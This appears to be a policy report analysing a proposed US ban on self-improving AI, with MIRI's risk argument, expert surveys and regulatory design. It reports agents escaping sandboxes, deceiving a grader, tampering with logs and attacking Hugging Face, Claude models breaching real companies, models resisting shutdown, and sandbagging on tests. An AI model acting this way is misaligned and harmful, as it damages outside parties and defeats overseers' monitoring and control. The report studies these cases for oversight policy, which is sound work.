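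In the second premise, to "aim" at a result means to keep steering toward it. MIRI does not claim that AI systems have desires or feelings. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which has neither but adjusts to every obstacle and keeps playing to win. A system has to steer toward a result in this way to finish a long task in an unpredictable world. Labs want this ability because customers will pay for it.

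Engineers reward an AI system for good behavior in training rather than programming that behavior directly. This reinforces whatever internal processes produce the behavior. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste matched good nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful might end up pursuing something that coincided with helpfulness only during training.

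The analogy is loose, because labs constantly test and retrain their models, while natural selection involves no deliberate inspection or correction. Today's models also mostly do what users ask. MIRI answers that good behavior under observation is poor evidence about a system that can recognize a test. That answer supports the premise as worded above, because "not reliably" only requires that developers cannot tell whether a system's aims are right. It is not enough to support MIRI's 90% figure, which requires the aims to be wrong in nearly every case.

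Self-improvement makes the problem in premise 3 worse. Suppose a model that helps train its successor has a slight tendency to treat a passing grade as success even when the work is bad. It may then give high marks to successors with the same fault. If people need a month to examine a new model and self-improvement produces one every week, they will still be examining the first while the fifth is in training. MIRI also warns that when developers train a model to stop expressing dangerous thoughts, they may only teach it to hide them, which would make those thoughts harder for later inspectors to find.

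AI systems that can do the work of millions of researchers could also speed up the search for faults in new systems, but only if people can trust the AI doing the checking, which is in doubt. MIRI's reasoning suggests that self-improvement might also slow down because a system that cares about its goal should be reluctant to build a more powerful successor with a different one. That reluctance would protect the system's goal rather than human goals. If the system had the wrong goal and learned to pass it on reliably, its successor would have the wrong goal too.

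For the fourth premise, MIRI argues that a system could resist being shut down without having a survival instinct. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, keeps its present goal and has more money, influence and computing power. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, treats whether AI systems would seek power and whether they would get it as separate questions.

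A critic could point out that an AI system depends on chips, electricity and the people who maintain both, and that its operators can cut the power. But the operators would first have to notice the danger, and then be willing to shut down a system that thousands of customers rely on. Shutting down one building also wouldn't stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

The last premise is the hardest to test. MIRI argues that a powerful system indifferent to people would compete with them for resources and control, because people use land and energy and might build a rival AI. But killing everyone would be difficult, and sparing some people might take very little of the system's resources. MIRI might reply that a system that gives human life no weight wouldn't give up even that much. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects people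 to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better methods. He adds, "If that happens then most people could die," according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which is weaker than saying that everyone will die. The difference probably doesn't matter to a legislator, since the death of most people would be reason enough to act.

### The Hugging Face break-in

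In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gave researchers their best look so far at misaligned behavior outside a staged experiment. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent had to retrieve hidden data from a program by using one specified flaw. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, closed computing environments that should have kept them apart, but they found each other. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

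Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the trouble began with impossible exercises. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software.

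About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within four hours, they worked out how to generate the flag for any exercise, according to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the *Brief independent investigation*. Submitting these flags would have earned them a perfect score. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They spent days trying to deceive this grader, which OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not have.

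One agent with a large budget organized much of this work by handing out hundreds of assignments. Other agents risked failing their own exercises by running experiments to gather information for the group. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day about 700 agents joined an attack on the company. They seem to have attacked mainly to find records showing how the grader worked. Many already considered their exercises impossible and had little use for the answers.

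Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' written reasoning, which shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their peers. Over 90% of the agents already established on the board took part. At least one agent declined, reasoning that the attack was malicious and should be avoided. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation highlighted this reasoning and proposed that researchers honor the agent by name.

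The attack mostly subsided on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. The investigators had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. The agreed questions did not cover whether the episode was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI has disclosed that agents had been using such message boards in training since May.

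The three investigators also had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5% of the attackers. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model had deliberately lied, but doubted that they would have caught it. This shows the difficulty with premise 3 on a small scale. People already need AI to check what AI has done, and the AI doing the checking can share the faults of the AI it checks.

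### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic searched its records after the OpenAI break-in and found four cases in which its Claude models had entered real companies' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises provided by the same outside supplier. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic was most worried about Claude Mythos 5. This model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after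 it was unable to abort its task.

The fourth model, an internal one, eventually worked out that its surroundings were real and stopped attacking. But when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Anthropic at first thought these were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it later changed its mind. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. When Anthropic edited the record to make this more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes the two faults as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever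 way lets it continue.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. But the company's cyber safeguards, which it had switched off for the exercises, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models always stated, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

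A company investigating itself has an incentive to be lenient, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. A fifth case is also outside the assessment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the internet after the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately gave it access.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos regards the incidents both companies disclosed as containment failures that familiar security practice could have prevented. He is right that a properly closed sandbox would have stopped every case at Anthropic. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI's experience supports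 them. In early July, it paused some tests after agents overloaded the software store. It repaired a flaw and restarted with a clean copy, but within a day agents were exchanging messages through the store again.

The incidents are good evidence for the second premise, because developers at two leading labs got behavior they did not intend and, at Anthropic, had not foreseen. The incidents also show how the ordinary aim of passing a test can lead an AI to commit a serious crime without any hostility to people, broadly in line with MIRI's argument.

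The evidence on whether AI models resist correction is mixed. OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, but the cases investigators found were small trials meant to fool the automated grader. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some ended their own runs early to send the group information, which is evidence against a drive to survive. At Anthropic, each model worked alone, stuck to its exercise and did not try to hide what it had done.

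None of this is direct evidence that AI could cause extinction. No agent tried to kill anyone, and none is known to have had a goal beyond its assigned work or the group's cheating. The idea that the same single-mindedness would lead a much more capable system to kill people is an extrapolation. One of the investigators nevertheless calls the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and thinks it might be the last.

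### Would a model let people switch it off?

Palisade Research had tested the fourth premise more directly a year earlier. It gave models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown. Critics objected that the instructions were unclear, so Palisade told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". This lowered most models' resistance, but Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*.

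A team at Google DeepMind built a similar test and varied the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version 1,000 times. It counted anything other than immediate obedience as a failure, a stricter standard than Palisade's. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these results:

| What the model knew | Obeyed at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
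| A shutdown message might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| The shutdown would come only after it finished its work | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each with DeepMind's clearer wording. DeepMind concludes that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. It sees a risk of accidents from such confusion, but little evidence that models value their own survival. In many of the disobedient runs, the model also remarked that the shutdown might be part of the puzzle.

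Palisade favors a similar explanation. It suspects that training teaches some models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions. Neither group's explanation relies on a survival instinct, and neither does MIRI's argument. A commenter on DeepMind's post argues that the models did exactly what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, because they noticed that being shut down would prevent them from finishing. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning only for now, and developers cannot write one for every harmful shortcut a smarter system might find. Another commenter replies that reluctance to abandon one assigned task is not evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation.

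Both are plausible, and the experiment cannot settle the matter. The two sets of results show how much the wording matters. o3 never resisted under DeepMind's clearer instructions, but it still sabotaged some shutdowns under Palisade's, as did Grok 4. DeepMind does not claim that its wording would work in every setting. Later results also conflict. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a DeepMind finding that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language and still saw Gemini 3 Flash disable the shutdown mechanism of another model it had worked well with.

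### What probability do experts give?

In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the AI labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to align AI, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios reports that many people took this for a blunder or marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Others have given similar figures, including Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%) and Elon Musk (as much as 20%).

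Surveys are a better guide than famous names, though each asked something different:

| Who answered | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030 | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | median 10% |
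| The same panel, assuming slow progress | The same | median 2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Adapted from the 2023 question, with an added condition that AI development is "unimpeded" | median between 40% and 60% |

The 2023 figures come from a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked 2,778 researchers differently worded questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers to one of those questions with the Harvard audience's answers. The mean is far above the median because a minority gave very high numbers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four versions of the question produced a median of 5% and the fourth produced 10%, so the result does not depend on a single wording. Another question asked respondents to assume that AI would come to outperform people at every task. *An International Agreement to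 Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents then gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

The newer figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, don't measure extinction, because they concern a disaster that more than four-fifths of humanity might survive. The estimates depend heavily on the pace of AI progress. The median expert gave a 1% chance of such a disaster by 2030 if progress is rapid, and 0.08% if it is slow.

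The estimates vary partly because the questions differ. "Doom" can mean that everyone dies, or that everyone lives but no longer decides anything important, and the period in question can be ten years or a century. The estimates also depend on who answers. People who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than the average machine-learning researcher, and those who work on AI safety may have chosen the field because they were worried. Even the same person can give very different numbers. MIRI quotes Hinton suggesting a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years as advice to governments, and elsewhere putting the existential threat at more than 50%.

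The structure of the argument spreads the answers further. Suppose someone gives each of the five premises the same probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The probability of all five is that number multiplied by itself five times over:

0.98^5 ≈ 90%

0.55^5 ≈ 5%

0.16^5 ≈ 0.01%

MIRI's leaders would need to be about 98% sure of every step. Someone who thought each step slightly more likely than not would end up near the median AI researcher's estimate, while someone who doubted them all would be close to that of Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%. Moderate disagreements about each step therefore produce very large disagreements about the conclusion. The calculation leaves out other routes to disaster, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, which would raise the total.

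### Researchers with other priorities

Experts who think the danger is negligible may reject the premises or may never have studied them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Only 21% of surveyed experts had heard of instrumental convergence, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). This makes their low estimates weaker evidence. It doesn't make the worried experts right, since people who find an argument convincing are also the most likely to keep reading about it.

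The 3% in that article's title comes from a University College London survey with open-ended questions. Intelligibberish, a small website and not an ideal source, contrasts this with surveys that ask for the probability of a named disaster and may suggest the idea to respondents. Both kinds of result can be accurate, because a researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 5% might still mention disinformation first when asked what worries her about AI.

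Other critics argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from harms AI already causes, including biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs, and flatters AI companies by making their products sound almost omnipotent. There is some support for putting lesser disasters first. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, most often through cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. But the importance of these harms is not evidence against the risk of extinction. Inspectors who could make labs contain their agents would be useful against both break-ins like last summer's and anything worse.

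### What a small probability can justify

A risk does not have to be likely to be worth reducing. Suppose a pause delays useful AI by two years, and that this AI would have saved a million lives a year through better medicine. The pause then costs two million lives. There are about eight billion people, so it breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

2 million ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 4,000, or 0.025 percentage points.

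If the risk is 5%, the median estimate from 2023, the pause would break even by reducing it to 4.975%. Any further reduction would be a net gain, and counting future generations would make that gain vastly larger. If the risk is 0.01%, LeCun's upper limit, the pause would not be worthwhile, because even eliminating the risk would save only 800,000 lives on average. The result also depends on how much the pause reduces the risk, which may be very little even if the risk is high.

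The usual objection is that these probabilities are guesses. Insurers can estimate a 5% risk from thousands of past claims, but nobody has ever observed a superintelligence. When the stakes are this large, a made-up change of 0.025 percentage points can justify almost any policy or its opposite. A pause might raise the risk of extinction by the same amount, by pushing research toward less careful developers or delaying an AI system that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. No survey can measure effects that small. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concedes that no objective probability is available, but still considers experts' estimates useful for setting priorities.

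The objection is very strong against a one-in-a-million chance but rather weaker against 5% or 10%, since people insure against risks of that size. It also doesn't answer another argument for a pause, which is based on how regulators license aircraft. They require the manufacturer to show that an aircraft is safe, rather than asking the public to guess how likely it is to crash. If Congress treated frontier AI the same way, Hubinger's 10% estimate would hardly matter. He also said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, and a regulator could refuse a license for that reason alone.

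## What exactly would the ban forbid?

Khanna's summary contains two prohibitions. In Stan's wording, they would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that independently change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The bill's wording may differ.

In practice, the ban would prohibit developers from building or running such models. The bill would have to settle whether a developer breaks the law only when a model does what the ban forbids, or as soon as the model is able to. Under the first rule, a lab could keep a model that can design its successor if it used the model only for other work, such as writing code for an online shop. The second rule would prohibit the lab from having the model at all.

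The second prohibition looks clearer than the first. An engineer can compare a shutdown control before and after a test to see whether the model has changed it. Containment is harder to assess, because a model can escape through an existing flaw without changing anything. For example, OpenAI's agents passed messages through a shared store of software before they attacked Hugging Face, and a lawyer could argue that they only used a weakness they had found.

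Core objectives are even harder to identify, because no file inside a model lists its goals. Training leaves them spread across billions of numbers. A regulator could most easily apply the phrase to the written instructions that a developer gives a model. The words "their own" also leave a gap, because a model that trained its successor to pursue different goals would not have changed its own. Only the first prohibition could apply in that case.

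### When would the ban end?

The ban would last until federal safety rules exist and an agency approves the activity, so writing the rules would not be enough to end it.

It is unclear what "the activity" means here. If it means self-improvement in general, a single decision by the agency would end the ban for everyone. If it means a particular project at a particular lab, the ban would become a permanent licensing requirement. Each lab would have to apply, and an approval for OpenAI would not cover Anthropic.

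The ban could be short if a new agency adopts existing testing standards as interim rules and approves its first application within months. It could also last indefinitely if the agency has no director, has too few staff to read the applications, or demands a proof of safety that nobody can supply. Congress could prevent this by having the ban expire on a set date unless the agency renews it.

The agency would formally decide when the ban ends, but in practice the president would probably choose its head, Congress would set its budget, and courts would hear complaints from labs it had refused. The ban could therefore last anywhere from a few months to ten years, depending on the administration. The rival bill that Sanders and Casar summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is similarly open-ended. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running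 and has set clear rules.

There is a good argument for not setting an end date for the ban, since a fixed date could arrive before anyone has learned to control self-improving systems. But if any federal rule counts as a guardrail, a weak one would satisfy the first half of the condition for ending the ban, and the decision would then depend entirely on the agency's judgment.

### Earlier attempts to draw the line

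Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea of self-improving machines to I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could also design better machines. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, remarks that the idea stayed abstract and futuristic until recently. That may be why proposals to ban self-improving AI are so new.

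Chinese and Western scientists wrote an early red line on self-improving AI in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The red line also covers a system that creates new AI systems at least as capable as itself.

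The statement is not binding. The scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the organizers' side.

The Beijing line requires human "assistance" as well as approval, so a lab could not comply by having an engineer approve everything without reading it. The scientists did not specify how much assistance is needed, but they did call for ways to measure whether a system had crossed the line, before any system came close. There is still "no consensus" on what oversight should look like, according to the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that is writing guidance for self-improving systems with developers and researchers.

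*A Narrow Path*, a plan that staff of the campaign group ControlAI published later in 2024, is stricter. It aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and one of its conditions is "No AIs improving other AIs". A reader objected online that this rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. One of the plan's writers answered that it applied only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimization rather than by people writing code. The reader replied that this would still cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, because developers find a model's internal numbers by optimization.

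The exemption protects ordinary software but not the models that labs now use to write code and run experiments, which are all found systems. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is broader still and would ban activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), whether or not an AI system carries them out.

### Six cases and two readings

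Khanna's first prohibition could follow either model. On a narrow reading, it would forbid AI to improve AI with no human in the loop. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) similarly defines recursive self-improvement as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance". *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) gives a more exact definition, in which the AI system thinks of a change to itself or its successor, makes the change, tests it and adopts it, all with no person involved. Taken literally, this definition excludes any system in which a person takes part in even one of those steps.

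On a broad reading, the ban would cover any AI that materially speeds up work on its successor, no matter who approves the result. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, draws the same contrast. It calls research "fully automated" when AI systems run the entire process, and "automated" when people use AI to speed it up at all.

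The table shows how both readings apply to six cases, with a column for the second prohibition. Khanna has not published the bill's text, so the answers are this report's analysis.

| Case | Does the narrow reading forbid it? | Does the broad reading forbid it? | Does the second prohibition forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer accepts training code that an AI wrote | No | Yes | No |
| A model writes and grades its successor's training data | No, if people decide whether to use the data | Yes | No |
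| Agents choose and run experiments overnight | No, if a person reviews the results before anyone builds on them | Yes | No |
| A program searches automatically for the best training settings | Probably not | Only if an AI model runs the search | No |
| A deployed agent rewrites its own memory or instructions | Possibly | Probably not | Yes, if it changes its core objectives |
| A model alters its own logging | No | No | Unclear |

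The broad reading would cover too much, as the first case shows. AI already writes most of the new code at Anthropic, so the company would have to change how nearly all of its engineers work. Under the narrow reading, the engineer's approval makes the code legal even if she only glanced at it, so the ban would cover too little.

Whether AI-generated training data counts as having a human in the loop depends on whether the law is applied to the whole project or to each judgment within it. Suppose a model writes and grades ten million examples. A person who spent five seconds on each would need almost seven years of full-time work to check them. The project as a whole has a human in the loop, since someone decided to use the data, but the individual judgments involve hardly any human input. This is also one of the most worrying of the six cases, because a fault in the model that does the grading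 can pass directly to its successor.

The same question applies to how often someone checks the overnight experiments. A person who reads the results each morning can stop a bad line of work after one round. If she reads them only on Fridays and each night's best change goes into the next night's experiments, the agents complete several rounds before anyone checks.

Automatic searches for training settings are much older than today's agents. A program might try fifty values for how far a model adjusts after each mistake, and keep the best. No person approves each trial, but the program does not get better at searching, so there is no self-improvement loop. A definition based only on the absence of a human would cover this routine work, unless it also required that the program making the improvements get better at making them.

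The memory case depends on what the "self" in self-improvement is, a question Salvaggio raises. An agent is a model plus its instructions, notes and tools. If it writes itself a note that a client wants prices in euros, it does its job better from then on without any human involvement, but the model hasn't changed. Taken literally, Ginns and colleagues' definition could cover this, since it includes changes to the system itself. The broad reading probably wouldn't, because the note does nothing for a successor, so the narrow reading could forbid something the broad one allows.

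The summary's treatment of logging may be a mistake. A model that turns off its own logs does not get better at anything, so the first prohibition does not apply. The second covers goals, containment and shutdown controls. Logging appears only in the list of things that employees may not disable, as a separate item from containment. A model might therefore not violate the ban by turning off a log, even though an employee could be prosecuted for doing so. The case is realistic, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tampered with records of their own actions. Khanna could fix the gap by adding "logging" to the second prohibition.

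### Oversight or speed

The better reading depends on whether the concern is that people will stop overseeing the work or that AI will improve too fast for anyone outside the labs to keep up. On the second concern, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that governments could fail to notice new threats, such as AI help with weapons or cyberattacks, in time to prepare defenses.

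The narrow reading addresses the loss of oversight but does little about speed. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, and this happened while the company's employees were still closely involved in most of the work. If that pace is already dangerous, a rule that requires only a human in the loop would not help. The broad reading would slow development, but it would also outlaw much of what frontier labs do today.

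The bill's title and the words "on their own" in Stan's account suggest that Khanna mainly wants to preserve oversight. This evidence is weak, because those words may apply only to the second prohibition.

Ginns and colleagues propose a middle position between the two readings. Before each project, people would sort the AI's expected actions by risk, and routine work could go ahead at full speed. The AI would need written approval to change the training process for the next model or the tests people will use to judge it. Creating a successor or putting one into use would always require a human's consent. A regulator can more easily find out when a lab started using a new model and who agreed to it than decide whether people were involved enough in thousands of smaller choices. But a lab could make it unclear when a successor exists by updating one model a little every day and never officially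 declaring a new one.

### What could a regulator measure?

Whichever reading Congress chose, the agency would need a way to tell whether a lab had violated the ban. Fist and colleagues propose thresholds that would apply only once particular research activities reach a dangerous level. They hope people who disagree about the danger could then agree in advance on what should trigger a response. For example, someone who expects AI research to hit a bottleneck should not mind a threshold she thinks no lab will reach.

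U.S. Rep. George Whitesides has introduced the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), which would apply to developers that agree to federal testing before release. On request, they would have to disclose how far they used AI to build the model being tested, and they could be asked to estimate how much of that use had no human review. The bill sets no limit on unreviewed use, but a regulator could use the estimate to set one.

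A lab could lower its official share of unreviewed work without changing much. If one engineer approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, but the official share is still zero. The lab could also count tasks differently. If agents do 1,000 tasks and nobody reviews 100 of them, the share is 10%. If the lab splits the other 900 into 1,900 smaller tasks, the share falls to 5%. In response, auditors could time the reviews or plant errors to see how many the reviewers catch.

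**Computing power.** Computing power is easier to measure than human attention. A similarly named California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cap the share of computing power that the largest labs devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. A state office would adjust both limits every quarter, and independent evaluators would verify monthly reports on how each lab uses its chips, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

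It is hard to decide what a chip is being used for, because an experiment that makes a model better at programming can count as either product development or self-improvement. A cap set as a share of a lab's chips also rises as the lab buys more. Under a 10% limit, a lab with a million chips may use 100,000 for self-improvement, and 200,000 after it buys another million. Better software has a similar effect. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the estimate that Chan and colleagues use, the same chips do about six times as much training after a year. Quarterly adjustments could keep up only if the state office knew how fast efficiency was rising inside each lab.

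**Research ability.** Whitesides's bill would also require federal testers to evaluate whether a frontier system can do AI research autonomously. Such a test doesn't rely on a lab's own reports of how it uses its models. However, a ban based on this test would restrict a lab even if it used a capable model only to serve customers. It would also give the lab a reason to make the model look weak, for example by training it to refuse research tasks during tests. A model that recognizes a test might also underperform without anyone instructing it to.

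Even a test run honestly may not give a usable number. Suppose the law banned models that can complete tasks longer than 40 hours. By METR's estimates, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal if the runs in which it cheated counted as failures, and illegal if METR counted them as successes or left them out.

**Speed of progress.** The agency could instead measure how fast a lab's models are improving, whatever the cause. This most directly addresses the danger that AI will advance faster than governments can respond, but it would detect a speedup only after it had happened, and the result would depend on the measure used. In August, Anthropic's own benchmarks already suggested that progress had sped up, but Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent change in pace, according to Fist and colleagues. A lab could also delay testing its best models to make its progress look smoother.

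Each of the four measures is weak alone, but a lab would find it hard to cheat on all of them at once. Suppose a lab reports that people review nearly everything. If its research staff has not grown while its AI-designed experiments use five times as many chips as before, an inspector has good reason to doubt the report. Fist and colleagues list figures that would help with such comparisons, including staff numbers, how often people step in on each type of task, and how much computing power goes to AI-designed rather than human-designed experiments. Labs publish few of these figures, and no federal law makes them publish more. Fist and colleagues would leave most of this disclosure voluntary.

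### A vague rule with criminal penalties

A fuzzy boundary is a more serious problem when someone could go to prison than when the worst outcome is a letter from a regulator. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, or that lets prosecutors charge whomever they like.

*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that Sanders and Casar's bill would cover AI that already exists. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. It bans any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the ability to automate AI research. The sponsors state in their press release that today's models can already automate research, so by their account the bill would seem to outlaw existing products. Its penalties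 apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

The complaint is weaker against Khanna's plan as Stan describes it. The reported penalties are for employees who disable safeguards and people who knowingly deploy an unauthorized system, not for an engineer who left agents running overnight. Turning off a kill switch is a fairly definite act, and the word "knowingly" excludes honest mistakes.

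The vagueness could still matter indirectly. If "unauthorized" includes any model that a lab built with forbidden self-improvement, an employee who releases a model needs to know which self-improvement is forbidden. Cautious lawyers would then tell staff to avoid anything close to it, and labs would give up some work that Congress never meant to ban. The agency could reduce this problem by publishing worked examples, like the six cases above, and by answering labs' questions before a project begins.

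### Would the ban stop safety research?

AI systems can also look for ways to make AI safer, and a broad ban might stop them. Fist and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time (five to seven days). The experiment covered only one problem and two people, so it does not show that AI is better at safety research in general, but it does show that a ban could hold back useful safety work. That loss would matter more if self-improving AI is as dangerous as Khanna believes.

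The obvious answer, an exemption for safety research, would be easy to abuse because labs could truthfully describe a good part of their ordinary work as safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and research assistant. A program that finds errors in a model's reasoning can also serve as the grader in the next model's training.

Defenders of the ban have a fairly good reply. The narrow reading would allow most automated safety research, as long as people choose the questions and check the results. Even under the broad reading, the agency could approve safety projects first, since the ban would lift for approved activities once the guardrails exist. Labs that can't use their chips and researchers for self-improvement might also put more of them into safety. Fist and colleagues want policy to encourage that shift, though they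 prefer incentives tied to thresholds over a general ban. The reply is weakest for the period before the agency opens, when nobody could approve anything.

Congress could cover that period with an exemption based on what the research produces rather than its stated purpose. Agents could study existing models, search for their faults and test new monitors, but could not train a more capable model. An inspector can check compliance with that limit more easily than a lab's motives. The rule would still block safety methods that researchers can only test by training a stronger model, and those methods may matter most for controlling it.

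## How would licenses, inspectors and penalties work?

Under Khanna's plan, any of the four labs would need the new agency's permission to train a new model and again to deploy it. Tests between those two steps would have to follow the agency's standards, and auditors would watch from inside the lab. The lab would also have to buy liability insurance before releasing the model.

### A license to train

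The agency would license training, but the summary sets no threshold for deciding whether a fifth company would need a license too. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with over $100 million of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. The revenue test wouldn't work for a training license, because Heron earns nothing before it exists. The agency would have to rely on the planned size of the training run.

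A nuclear regulator can study a reactor's design before construction, but Heron's developers can't say in advance what Heron will be able to do. A training license could therefore mostly cover the lab's security, its plans for monitoring the training run, and the points at which it must stop and test. For example, the agency could require a test each time the total computing power used to train Heron doubles.

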